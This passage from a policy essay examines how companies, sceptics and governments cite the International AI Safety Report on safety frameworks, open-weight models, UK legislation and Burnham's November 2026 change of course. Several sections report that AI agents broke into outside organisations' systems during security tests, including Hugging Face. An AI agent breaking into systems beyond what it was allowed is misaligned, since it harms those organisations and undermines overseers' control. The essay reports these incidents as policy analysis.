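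The finding therefore supports the claim that companies have begun to regulate themselves, but it does not show that self-regulation works. Critics who call the frameworks worthless also go too far, because there is little evidence that the frameworks either work or fail.

Some summaries mention both the adoption of frameworks and the differences in how companies apply them. The Frontier Model Forum followed its claim of consensus by acknowledging "significant variation" in how companies implement the frameworks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an update from late 2025, gives the figure of 12 and immediately adds that implementation "can be mixed". Lawyers at Covington also report the 12 frameworks on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, and note that there is "no unified approach". They leave out the doubts about whether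 the frameworks work, which would probably matter more to a company deciding how far to trust a supplier's framework.

### Open-weight models

Companies that publish their models' parameters, or weights, and companies that keep them private can both find support in the 2026 edition.

A company with open models can quote the benefits of open release that Bengio and colleagues list. Open release lets people who can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training adapt a leading model, for instance to a minority language. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and more researchers can look for flaws. A company with closed models can instead quote the risks listed a page later. An open model's safeguards are easier to remove, and its developer can't recall it, monitor its use or make everyone install a fix. Quoting only one list would be selective, because both bear on the decision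 to release a model.

Marginal risk, the danger that a release adds, is meant to help with that decision, but the 2026 edition warns that small increases can build up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, every company can fairly say that it added little, yet the risk rises by about 63% overall. A company that cites marginal risk without this warning leaves out the main problem with applying it one release at a time.

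Both supporters and opponents of open release can also cite the estimate that leading open models are less than a year behind leading closed ones. Supporters can use it to argue that users give up little by choosing an open model, and opponents can use it to argue that any dangerous capability in a leading closed model may soon be available to download.

Companies often make this argument without citing the report. In OpenAI's 2025 submission, Lehane called the question of open or closed AI "a false choice". OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since 2019, but it released two that August. Lehane also warned that the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities". The experts' point about removable safeguards applies to American open-weight models too. OpenAI reported that versions of its own open models fine-tuned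 for harmful purposes did not reach its high-capability thresholds, which is relevant evidence, though it comes from the developer.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, told the same US consultation that an open-source ecosystem "is good for the US economy" and that government should prioritise open-source models. The experts describe commercial benefits but don't recommend that governments prefer any type of model. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, which carry restrictive licence conditions, typically don't count as open source. Sharing code and data brings further benefits, so a company that publishes only weights can't claim all the advantages of open source.

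### Trade associations, vendors and law firms

*The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, reaches a more alarming conclusion than the executive summary it describes. It presents both halves of the evidence dilemma but omits the 12 safety frameworks, which would have reflected well on the industry.

According to techUK, the report "emphasises that the trajectory is clear", with AI capabilities in biological research advancing faster than the ability to govern them. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call the trajectory of AI progress to 2030 "uncertain" and write that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want biological weapons. techUK also says the report gives the international community the "urgent task" of developing frameworks to tell legitimate research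 from malicious intent. This sounds like a recommendation, but Bengio and colleagues say they don't make recommendations.

The association also writes that AI agents can complete programming tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". The experts' list of key developments gives about half an hour for tasks that agents complete reliably. A looser standard of success could produce a longer figure, but techUK doesn't mention such a standard. Its post also advertises its delegation and events at the India summit, so members may have read it mostly as a pre-trip briefing. Hasty summaries rarely omit good news, so I hesitate to attribute the errors to haste rather than lobbying.

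Vendors have a more obvious commercial interest. In Print in the Channel's *Industry Comments to International AI Safety Report 2026*, Sachin Agrawal, UK managing director of the business software company Zoho, quotes the words "deeply uncertain" to argue for "clear, enforceable regulation that gives confidence to innovators and the public". The quotation is fair, since the experts write that many aspects of AI's development remain deeply uncertain. Google also reasons from rapid change, but it prefers standards to legal thresholds. Each company adds its own view of how to respond to uncertainty.

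Agrawal also recommends strong data privacy as a way to reduce risks noted in the report, including deepfakes. The 2026 edition dropped privacy as a topic, so it offers little support for that recommendation. The article containing his statement also lists environmental pressures among the report's risks, although the experts had dropped those too.

The law firm Hill Dickinson turned the findings into advice for clients. One of the "key takeaways" in its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is that businesses using AI should strengthen "governance, contracts and oversight now". That may well be sensible, but it is the firm's advice, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding. The firm also lists biological threats with deepfakes and cyberattacks as misuse risks that are "rising fast", although the executive summary reports no biological attack.

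### Companies as reviewers and as sources

The 2026 edition lists 18 industry reviewers, including eight of the 12 companies whose safety frameworks it compares: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, appears among the civil society reviewers, so the industry list understates how many business interests saw a draft.

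Bengio and colleagues decided which comments to adopt, so a company that reviewed a draft didn't necessarily endorse the result. The acknowledgements list names but no comments, so readers can't tell what changes any company asked for or whether those changes were made. The published text still includes the doubts about company frameworks, which is some evidence that reviewers didn't control it, though an earlier draft may have been harsher.

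AI companies also supply some of the report's evidence. The experts rely on the companies' security analyses to show that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks, and on developers' figures for how often attacks on their models succeed. A developer that cites this evidence from the report may partly be citing its own work or that of its competitors. The panel's review adds some credibility because independent researchers judged the material worth including, but they didn't repeat the measurements.

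## How sceptics of catastrophic risk cite the reports

People who doubt that AI threatens catastrophe disagree about regulation. Innovation-first sceptics think governments shouldn't write new rules for harms that nobody has yet suffered. Critics focused on present harms often want more regulation of problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and they suspect that talk of catastrophe distracts from them. The International AI Safety Report contains useful material for both groups, but they make some of their main arguments without it.

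### Innovation-first sceptics

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. He argues against new rules because they impose costs as soon as they take effect, and small companies struggle most with the paperwork, while the harm they address may never happen. If it does, he says, governments can already use product recalls, consumer protection law and civil rights law, and victims can go to court.

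Thierer made this case in March 2025, in comments he signed for the R Street Institute when the US government asked for input on its AI Action Plan. He objected to treating innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of "hypothetical harms" from products that companies had not yet developed or widely deployed. He quoted Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit at length but never mentioned the International AI Safety Report, published that January. He did cite other official reports that suited his argument better, from a House of Representatives task force on AI and from Mario Draghi on European competitiveness.

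Thierer is also more accepting of speculation about benefits. He supports the claim that AI could drive "explosive economic growth" by citing a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who later joined the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Explosive growth is at least as hypothetical as most of the harms. Thierer could answer that investors bear the loss if a forecast of benefits is wrong, whereas a mistaken rule binds everyone. That is a reasonable argument about who should bear the consequences of errors, but it doesn't justify calling only the forecasts of harm speculative.

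In September 2025, Adam Thierer testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state rules on frontier AI developers and models. He mentioned neither the International AI Safety Report nor the California report in the statement or its 53 footnotes. The second omission is more surprising, because California's governor had commissioned that report and it had come out only three months earlier. For support, Thierer cited complaints by three Democratic governors about a patchwork of state laws.

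He doesn't dismiss frontier safety, however. He wants two federal bodies to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and he argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He is also open to federal transparency requirements. Bommasani and colleagues also favour transparency in the California report, so he could have cited it on that point while arguing that Congress, rather than California, should act on it.

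Thierer could also have quoted the International AI Safety Report. "Most of the time, in most applications," Bengio writes in the 2025 edition, AI helps people and organisations be more effective. The 2026 edition describes its purpose as helping institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, which is close to what Thierer wants. But Bengio and colleagues add that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption", and that some of the risks are "already materialising, with documented harms". A sceptic who quoted the favourable passages fairly could no longer call all the harms hypothetical.

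Thierer left the reports out of these two documents, although lawmakers or officials had asked for advice on the subject the reports cover. He writes a great deal, so he may discuss them elsewhere.

### Critics focused on present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a very different sceptical argument in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new strategy of talking about threats to civilisation, which makes present harms seem small and the companies look like the only ones able to control their systems.

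Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them kept to it. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about existential risk from an open letter by AI executives, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

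These events fit his account, but also one in which the executives were worried and von der Leyen was worried about both extinction and European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril cites no internal document showing intent. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting but says it is more likely that the companies saw how powerful the message was and pushed ahead.

The companies haven't consistently followed the strategy of drawing attention to AI's risks either. In 2025 Google complained that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to those risks. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory national regulation is harder to interpret, because OpenAI also wants a national framework to override state laws on the same risks.

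Kayser-Bril doesn't mention any expert assessment. The 2026 edition, published two months before his article, would have given him a much better example than a speech from 2023. Its scope is narrower and leaves bias to other assessments, so a minister who reads only this report will learn less about discrimination than they would have from the previous edition.

The 2025 edition counts against Kayser-Bril's argument. Its chapters on risks start with the harm that fake content does to individuals, and a chapter on bias comes immediately before the one on loss of control. A panel worried about catastrophe could evidently study present harms too. The 2026 edition is narrower but still covers scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that these harms occur, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Neither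 Kayser-Bril nor the panel measures whether politicians who worry about catastrophe spend less time on present harms, so that question remains open.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of tobacco. It argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect certain risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay action. It says regulation should first aim to find and study AI risks. This criticism applies more directly to Thierer than to the executives Kayser-Bril has in mind.

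Both lessons could be right, because a company can cast doubt on one harm while warning about another. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube had recently argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Asking for more evidence also does not prove bad faith, and Casper and colleagues themselves call evidence irreplaceable in policymaking.

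### The Forum dispute over "limited evidence"

The most detailed sceptical reading of the International AI Safety Report is in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. The post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, argues that predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, rest on stories, improvised models and evidence about other questions. It calls existential risk from AI "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

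In the post's conclusion, the writer holds that evidence is always required and complains that people now commonly claim otherwise, giving the evidence dilemma as an example. The writer then quotes the 2025 key findings at length, including the downsides of both acting early and waiting. The writer also objects to "imminent AI advancements" and "impending risk" as emotive phrases that an expert panel shouldn't use when it has only limited evidence.

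One commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* replied that the quotation "says no such thing". It describes policymakers who lack "a large body of scientific evidence" and contrasts "limited evidence" with "stronger evidence", and none of this wording means that there is no evidence. The commenter blamed the writer's definition of evidence, which includes only high-quality studies that withstand scrutiny, so a policy supported by promising early studies would count as having none. The commenter added that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may have no better evidence behind it.

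The writer called this splitting hairs, arguing that the experts must be considering policy on insufficient evidence, even if they leave the choice to others, because there would be no dilemma if the evidence were sufficient. The writer also objected that the phrase "limited evidence" covers very different risks, since good studies exist on deepfakes but not on human extinction. Without a minimum standard, the writer argued, a creationist could present the existence of life as limited evidence for a creator.

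The commenter is right about the wording, since Bengio writes that the evidence may be limited, not that policymakers can do without it. The writer's second version of the charge is much stronger, because the passage does treat acting on limited evidence as a real option. But the writer is wrong to say that the experts "are advocating" decisions without sufficient evidence. The passage describes the drawbacks of both acting and waiting, and recommends neither.

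The commenter also reads too much into the passage, claiming that it contains the commenter's own argument that making policy on the best available evidence is acceptable. The passage contains no such judgement. Both people mistook a description of a choice for advice about it, and they differed mainly in whether they agreed with that advice.

The writer calls two phrases emotive. The first, "imminent AI advancements", is easy to defend because it covers benefits as well as risks in the original sentence, and OpenAI's o3 results arrived within weeks of the report's cut-off date. Bengio reused the wording in his note about those results. The writer has a better point about "impending risk", since calling a risk impending takes for granted that it is coming, which is the question in dispute. In their 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues state the dilemma without either phrase. They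 contrast acting too early with waiting for "conclusive data", which makes it clearer that some evidence already exists.

The post includes both halves of the dilemma, but its citation is selective because it also leaves out the text that follows the quotation. In that text, the 2025 edition describes early-warning systems, which tie action to evidence and so count directly against the charge that the experts want policy without evidence.

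The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The writer supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of *huoltovarmuus*, Finland's policy of keeping essential services running in a crisis, because this is cheap and useful in many emergencies. The writer also says that the report "lists many realistic threats", and that regulating them would be nice, though not the best use of charitable money. The commenter agrees that people should discount highly uncertain estimates and that many advocates fail to. They still disagree about how much evidence an expensive measure needs, and the quoted passage doesn't resolve this.

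### Sceptics among the contributors

Several sceptics worked on the international report, along with researchers known mainly for studying present harms, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of alarmists. One of the sceptics, Tamay Besiroglu, was in the writing group for the 2025 edition. That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world.

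| Researcher | Known for | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayash Kapoor | *AI Snake Oil*, a book on AI's risks and hype | Writing group | Writing group |
| Arvind Narayanan | *AI Snake Oil*, with Kapoor | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Tamay Besiroglu | *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | Writing group | Not listed |
| Deborah Raji | Testing facial recognition for bias | Writing group | Not listed |
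| Emma Strubell | Measuring the energy used to train AI | Writing group | Not listed |

Kapoor is a sceptic who values the report. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali quotes him criticising a "drastic shift" from evidence-based safety to speculation and existential risk, as Thierer might have done. But Kapoor considers the report an important overview of the evidence for countries that embrace AI, and he warns that companies will take more risks if governments openly disavow safety.

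Kapoor also influenced the text. According to Ali, he led a section on open models and argued that researchers should judge them by marginal risk. His example is a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which showed that a language model could help malicious people make a biological weapon. He said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. The 2025 edition records a consensus in favour of the marginal-risk approach, so a sceptic helped get one of the most useful ideas for sceptics into the report. But his example is about models from 2023, so it can't settle the question for those of 2025, when several developers couldn't rule out such help.

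Advocates of stronger rules can't treat the contributor list as a set of endorsements either. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Besiroglu, for example, had helped to write the report before he joined Barnett and colleagues in complaining that the AI safety community has "no standard argument to respond to" and no single unifying text. His complaint doesn't contradict that work, because the report reviews competing views rather than arguing one community's case.

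Raji and Strubell are missing from the 2026 list, and the 2026 edition no longer covers bias or the environment. The narrower scope may explain their absence, but critics such as Kayser-Bril could still point to a change in who writes the report as well as in what it covers.

### Admissions of disagreement

Sceptics could cite the experts' own doubts far more than they do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that "in many cases the report does not put forward confident views" because a consensus is still forming. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including how likely loss of control is in the next several years.

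Thierer, Kayser-Bril and the Forum writer quote none of this. The split would have been especially useful to the Forum writer, since a panel that included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell did not agree that loss of control was likely. A fair quotation would also have to include the experts who thought it likely or thought even a modest chance deserved attention.

That second half is awkward for both kinds of sceptic, which may be one reason they don't cite the passage. Those who describe the risk as an industry strategy would struggle to defend that view after quoting academics who take the risk seriously, although companies can exploit a sincere worry. Thierer would have to explain why he classes a danger as hypothetical when some specialists expect it within years.

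The experts' disagreement also doesn't show that the risk is low. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of a serious illness at 1% and another puts it at 40%, their disagreement isn't evidence that the lower figure is right. Bommasani and colleagues take the experts' disagreement as a sign of "fundamental uncertainty about the trajectory of AI", and Kapoor told Ali that it tends to show where researchers need to do more work, but neither treats it as reassurance.

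### After the summer of 2026

The sceptical texts covered here all predate the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. So these texts can't show whether sceptics have since changed what they cite. Only Kayser-Bril was writing after the 2026 edition came out, and he didn't use it.

The break-ins would require some changes to both arguments. Thierer could no longer call harm from autonomous agents hypothetical, though he could still argue that existing laws on hacking and liability are enough. Kayser-Bril separates documented injuries from imagined future ones, but when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company suffers a documented injury of a kind that people used to discuss as a future risk. The break-ins don't refute either argument, because they are far less severe than the end of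 civilisation.

Sceptics who quote the 2026 edition now also have to be careful about dates. Its finding that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control predates the summer's incidents, so readers can't use it to judge what the agents involved could do.

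## How governments cite the reports for decisions already taken

Governments, unlike campaigners or companies, make public decisions on dates that anyone can look up. Readers can therefore test whether an expert report influenced a decision by checking whether the decision changed between the date it was made and the date a minister cited the report for it. For example, a minister might announce a policy in March and cite a newly published report in support of it in May. If every clause is the same, the report can't have shaped the policy, and the citation is substantiating use. If the minister has dropped two clauses that the report's evidence counts against, the use may be instrumental.

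Governments can reasonably defend citing a report published after a decision, because later evidence can confirm a decision that was sound when they made it. For example, a council that built a flood wall in 2020 does nothing wrong by quoting a 2023 study of river levels at a budget meeting. It has to decide every year whether to maintain the wall, and the study is relevant to that decision. On this view, a late citation is a fault only if the council would have ignored a study that pointed the other way.

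The test also relies on the dates of ministers' public statements, so it can miss what officials learned earlier. The British government hosts the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and its officials could know what a draft contained months before a minister quoted the final text. An unchanged policy therefore doesn't prove that nobody in government learned anything.

### Britain's AI institute

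The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley summit, which also led to the report. The institute grew out of a taskforce for which the government had announced £100 million earlier that year, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The report's interim edition came out six months after the summit, so no edition can have informed the institute's founding. If anything, the institute has influenced the report, since it houses the report's secretariat.

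The UK government's statements about the early editions mostly described who backed them. Its May 2024 press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, presented the interim edition as research "supported by over 30 nations". In January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* went further and described 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", as well as by the UN, the EU and the OECD. That is wrong, because governments and organisations nominated only the advisory panel.

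The UK government also exaggerated the independence of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). On its web page for the report, it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but in the next sentence it describes "valuable input" from industry leaders, which the writers included "where needed". The writers did control the text, so the first claim would be true if it were about control. Both exaggerations are typical of legitimising use.

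Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, used the full 2025 edition to support the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to use AI for economic growth that he and the prime minister had announced earlier in January. In the press release of 29 January he said that the report would give decision-makers the evidence they need "to seize the opportunities of AI", which he called "a charge we are already leading". But the report does not cover AI's benefits, so it contains little evidence about how to seize those opportunities.

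Kyle was more accurate in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that enjoying AI's benefits safely would require managing the risks, and that the report made no policy recommendations. He also called the report "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety". The letter opens with the growth plan and doesn't identify anything in it that the report had changed or might change.

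Two weeks later, on 14 February, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not refer to the report. It lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, announces a new team on criminal misuse, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech.

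Kyle gave Parliament his explanation ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He cited the report for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He repeated the passage almost word for word in a letter to Onwurah the same day (Kyle, 2025).

Very little had changed between the announcement and the citation. The institute had the same remit, the same new team and the same partners. The later documents add one instruction to those in the press release, that the institute should take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Kyle justified it by saying that "a security risk is a security risk" wherever it comes from, and didn't connect it with the report.

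Kyle's stated reasons for renaming the institute make it unlikely that the 2025 edition prompted the change, although the report had already been out for 16 days. He called the new name a "logical next step", said it reflected priorities the team had always had, and told Onwurah that it matched what the public expected. He also said that the institute's work "won't change". Kraus describes a wider retreat from AI safety among democracies in 2025 and attributes it to the Trump administration's influence, competition with China and industry pressure, among other causes. The United States renamed its institute a few months after Britain did. The pressures Kraus lists seem a more likely reason for the new name than the report, which makes no recommendations.

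Every example in the February announcement involves a person using AI to do harm, so an MP could have concluded that the institute no longer cared about systems acting outside human control. Kyle cited the report for the narrower purpose of reassuring Parliament on that point. This is a fairly helpful example of substantiating use because it put on record that loss of control was still part of the institute's job.

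The citation was also selective. Kyle left out the experts' consensus about existing systems and their split over future ones, although his word "possibility" conveys some of the doubt. His omission of bias matters more. The law firm Wiggin, in *International AI Safety Report published*, lists biased and discriminatory models among the harms that the 2025 edition treats as well established. The researchers add that no combination of techniques fully resolves these problems. Kyle was describing which risks the institute should study, and he cited the report on a disputed future risk but omitted its finding on bias, an established risk that he had just ruled out.

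He told Parliament that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. Dividing the work that way may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the institute's priorities had never changed, because according to Kraus the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

### The frontier AI bill

A decision not to introduce a bill is harder to date than a change of name, because ministers rarely announce when they decide not to act. The promise of legislation is easier to find. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* summarises the government's reply to a Commons committee. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said they would shortly consult on rules for the few organisations developing the most powerful systems, and promised to give the institute a statutory basis.

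By February 2025 Onwurah was complaining that the bill had not appeared. She called this and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration "an apparent watering down of the UK's previous stance". In June 2025 an MP asked when proposals would come. Chris Bryant, a technology minister, replied that the government would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

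That December the MP Anneliese Dodds asked for a timetable and for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) reproduces the reply from Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister responsible for AI. He said that the government does "not speculate on legislation" and that the vast majority of AI should be regulated where people use it, through existing laws on data protection, equality and competition. In support, he cited the institute's record, including its tests of more than 30 models, but not the report.

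The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, and two ministers spoke about AI risk that day. In the launch statement carried by AAP, Narayan praised the report for providing "a strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions today", but he didn't name a decision. Westminster Brief (2026) records that a peer in the House of Lords cited the new edition and asked whether the government would set up a group of experts to study the approach of superintelligent AI. The minister did not mention the report or the proposed group, and answered that the institute was already testing frontier models against "clear red lines".

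The peer had slightly overstated the case by telling the House that a key finding was that capabilities were improving "more quickly than anticipated". The launch release describes rapid improvement but doesn't compare it with a forecast. A minister who wanted to engage with the report could have corrected this. Praising the report in a press release while declining to discuss it in Parliament is close to pure legitimising use.

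The government's position on legislation barely changed over the following months. In February, the minister in the Lords had promised to "legislate where necessary". In April, Narayan repeated the point about regulating AI where people use it in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

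He set out his measures to MPs the same day in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The most concrete part concerns cyber defence. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension. He also promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He announced no frontier AI bill, but was considering whether an existing bill on the cybersecurity of essential services could cover loss of control. The statement doesn't mention the report or any of its findings.

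His public reasons for not legislating had nothing to do with the report either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as saying he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

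The 2026 edition's warning about acting too early would have supported Narayan better, but the edition also warns about delay, and after the summer's break-ins that warning would probably have attracted more attention. These statements don't use the report to justify the delay, so the missing bill isn't a case of substantiating use.

### Australia and India

Australia's government uses the reports more quietly, publishing short summaries for the public, beginning with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). These name the country's nominee to the advisory panel (Bronwyn Fox for the 2025 edition, Liming Zhu of the national science agency for the update that November) and the Australian organisations that contributed. This is a mild form of legitimising use because it shows Australians that their country took part, though the summaries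 may be no more than a public information service.

The summaries don't link the report to any Australian decision, so there is no decision to put a date on. They come closest to a policy conclusion on the page about the November update. There the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains that outsiders find companies' safety commitments difficult to verify and that safeguards remain fragile against sophisticated attacks. It concludes that there is a need for "further research and practical solutions". A supporter of compulsory audits could conclude from the same findings that companies should have to open their records. The department chose a conclusion that requires no new law, much as Microsoft did with the 2025 edition.

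India had a more visible part in the 2026 edition. It hosted the summit for which the experts prepared the report, and its minister Ashwini Vaishnaw used his foreword to call for fair access to computing power and data. Appearing at the front of the report gives that political aim some of the experts' standing, while the report gains the visible support of a very large non-Western country. The foreword is therefore a legitimising use of the report, but it doesn't show that the report supported or altered any decision by the Indian government.

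### Why a report without recommendations suits ministers

In his January 2025 letter, Kyle told Onwurah that the report was a landmark and that it made no policy recommendations. If the experts had recommended licences for frontier models, a minister who welcomed the report would have had to say whether the government would introduce them. Instead, Kyle could welcome the whole report without committing the government to any policy.

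The lack of recommendations also makes it easier for governments to cite the reports in support of decisions they have already taken. A finding that AI systems might one day act outside human control is compatible with a security institute, a safety institute, a licensing law, or more research. A government that has already chosen any of these can cite the finding in support, and nothing in the report contradicts that choice.

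Reports that make recommendations are more trouble for governments. Ministers promised a frontier AI bill in a reply to a parliamentary committee, and they have had to answer questions about it ever since. When an Australian Senate committee reported on AI adoption, the government coordinated its reply across departments including the Treasury, Defence and Foreign Affairs. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements and made recommendations on each. The committee, whose members come from three parties, notes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Parliament expects ministers to say which recommendations they accept, not just to thank the committee for a strong evidence base.

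The international panel still has reasons not to make recommendations. A group with nominees from China, France and the United States might never have agreed on any, and a report that favoured licences would have lost the support of governments that oppose them. Even without recommendations, endorsing the report constrains governments somewhat. A minister who has praised the evidence will find it awkward to dismiss the risks later, and opponents can quote the report in Parliament, as the peer did in February. On that occasion, however, the minister left the report out of the answer and faced no visible consequences.

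### A change of course in November 2026

The closest British case of a leader citing experts while changing course involves a different document. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the previous day. The institute is a government body that tests models itself, so its letter isn't the same kind of expert assessment as the international report.

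Burnham quoted the institute's letter fairly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he read out the institute's belief that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, along with the admission that its staff "remain highly uncertain". The press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), omits that admission, but Burnham had the letter published the same afternoon, so anyone could compare the two.

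The dating test gives a mixed result, because some of what he announced was already public:

| Announced on 30 November | Already public before the letter? |
|---|---|
| AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Yes, Burnham had promised this at Labour's conference |
| International standards from the AI Security Institute | Partly, Narayan had promised an initial view on 12 October |
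| £500 million for testing, cyber defence and public services | Yes, in the Budget |
| A review of every department's cyber defences | No, but it followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions |
| A Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister | No |
| Four "guardrails" for an international agreement | Apparently not in this form |

The last two rows are the best candidates for instrumental use. A Cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister is a real change for Andy Burnham, who in the *Financial Times*'s judgement had treated AI as "largely peripheral" when he took office. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes that judgement and also cites Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it took both the letter and the cyberattack to get Burnham "truly exercised".

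The dates don't distinguish between those two causes. Ministers seldom create a Cabinet committee overnight, so Burnham had probably begun to change his mind before the date on the institute's letter. The institute's experts may still have influenced him, because he had been talking to its staff for several days. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the attack had forced the department's services offline only the week before.

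The change didn't include binding rules for AI developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had listed gaps it wanted the government to close, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous one.

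## Governments that set the reports aside: Paris and Washington

The British government has cited the International AI Safety Report to support decisions it had mostly already made. France and the United States have made decisions to which the report is relevant without citing, answering or disputing it. Their approach is harder to examine because governments seldom explain why they don't mention a report.

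A government that sets aside an expert report on AI risk might dispute its findings, deny that the body behind it has the right to assess the issue, or accept both the findings and the body's authority but refuse to change its policy. The evidence for each is quite different, though critics of Paris and Washington tend to treat all three as contempt for the science.

### The back room in Paris

The first full edition of Bengio's report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Governments had asked for the report to inform such meetings, but it got no place on the main stage. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the report as "quite literally pushed into a back room" while corporate executives took centre stage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentions the back room in RUSI's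 *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* and adds that people who wanted to present security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

Both writers were angry about the summit. Laura Caroli, writing more calmly in *France's AI Action Summit* for CSIS, a Washington think tank, also says the discussion happened at the side events, where she found Bengio "omnipresent". About 100 of these events took place over ten days. So people in Paris did discuss the report, but mostly away from the leaders' speeches.

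Anne Bouverot, who headed the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh reports the same dismissal in the opening address but does not name the speaker. Neither quotes more than those two words, so it is hard to know how she qualified them. If she meant loss of control, some of the report's experts would have agreed with her, but they were divided on the question, so "science fiction" describes it poorly.

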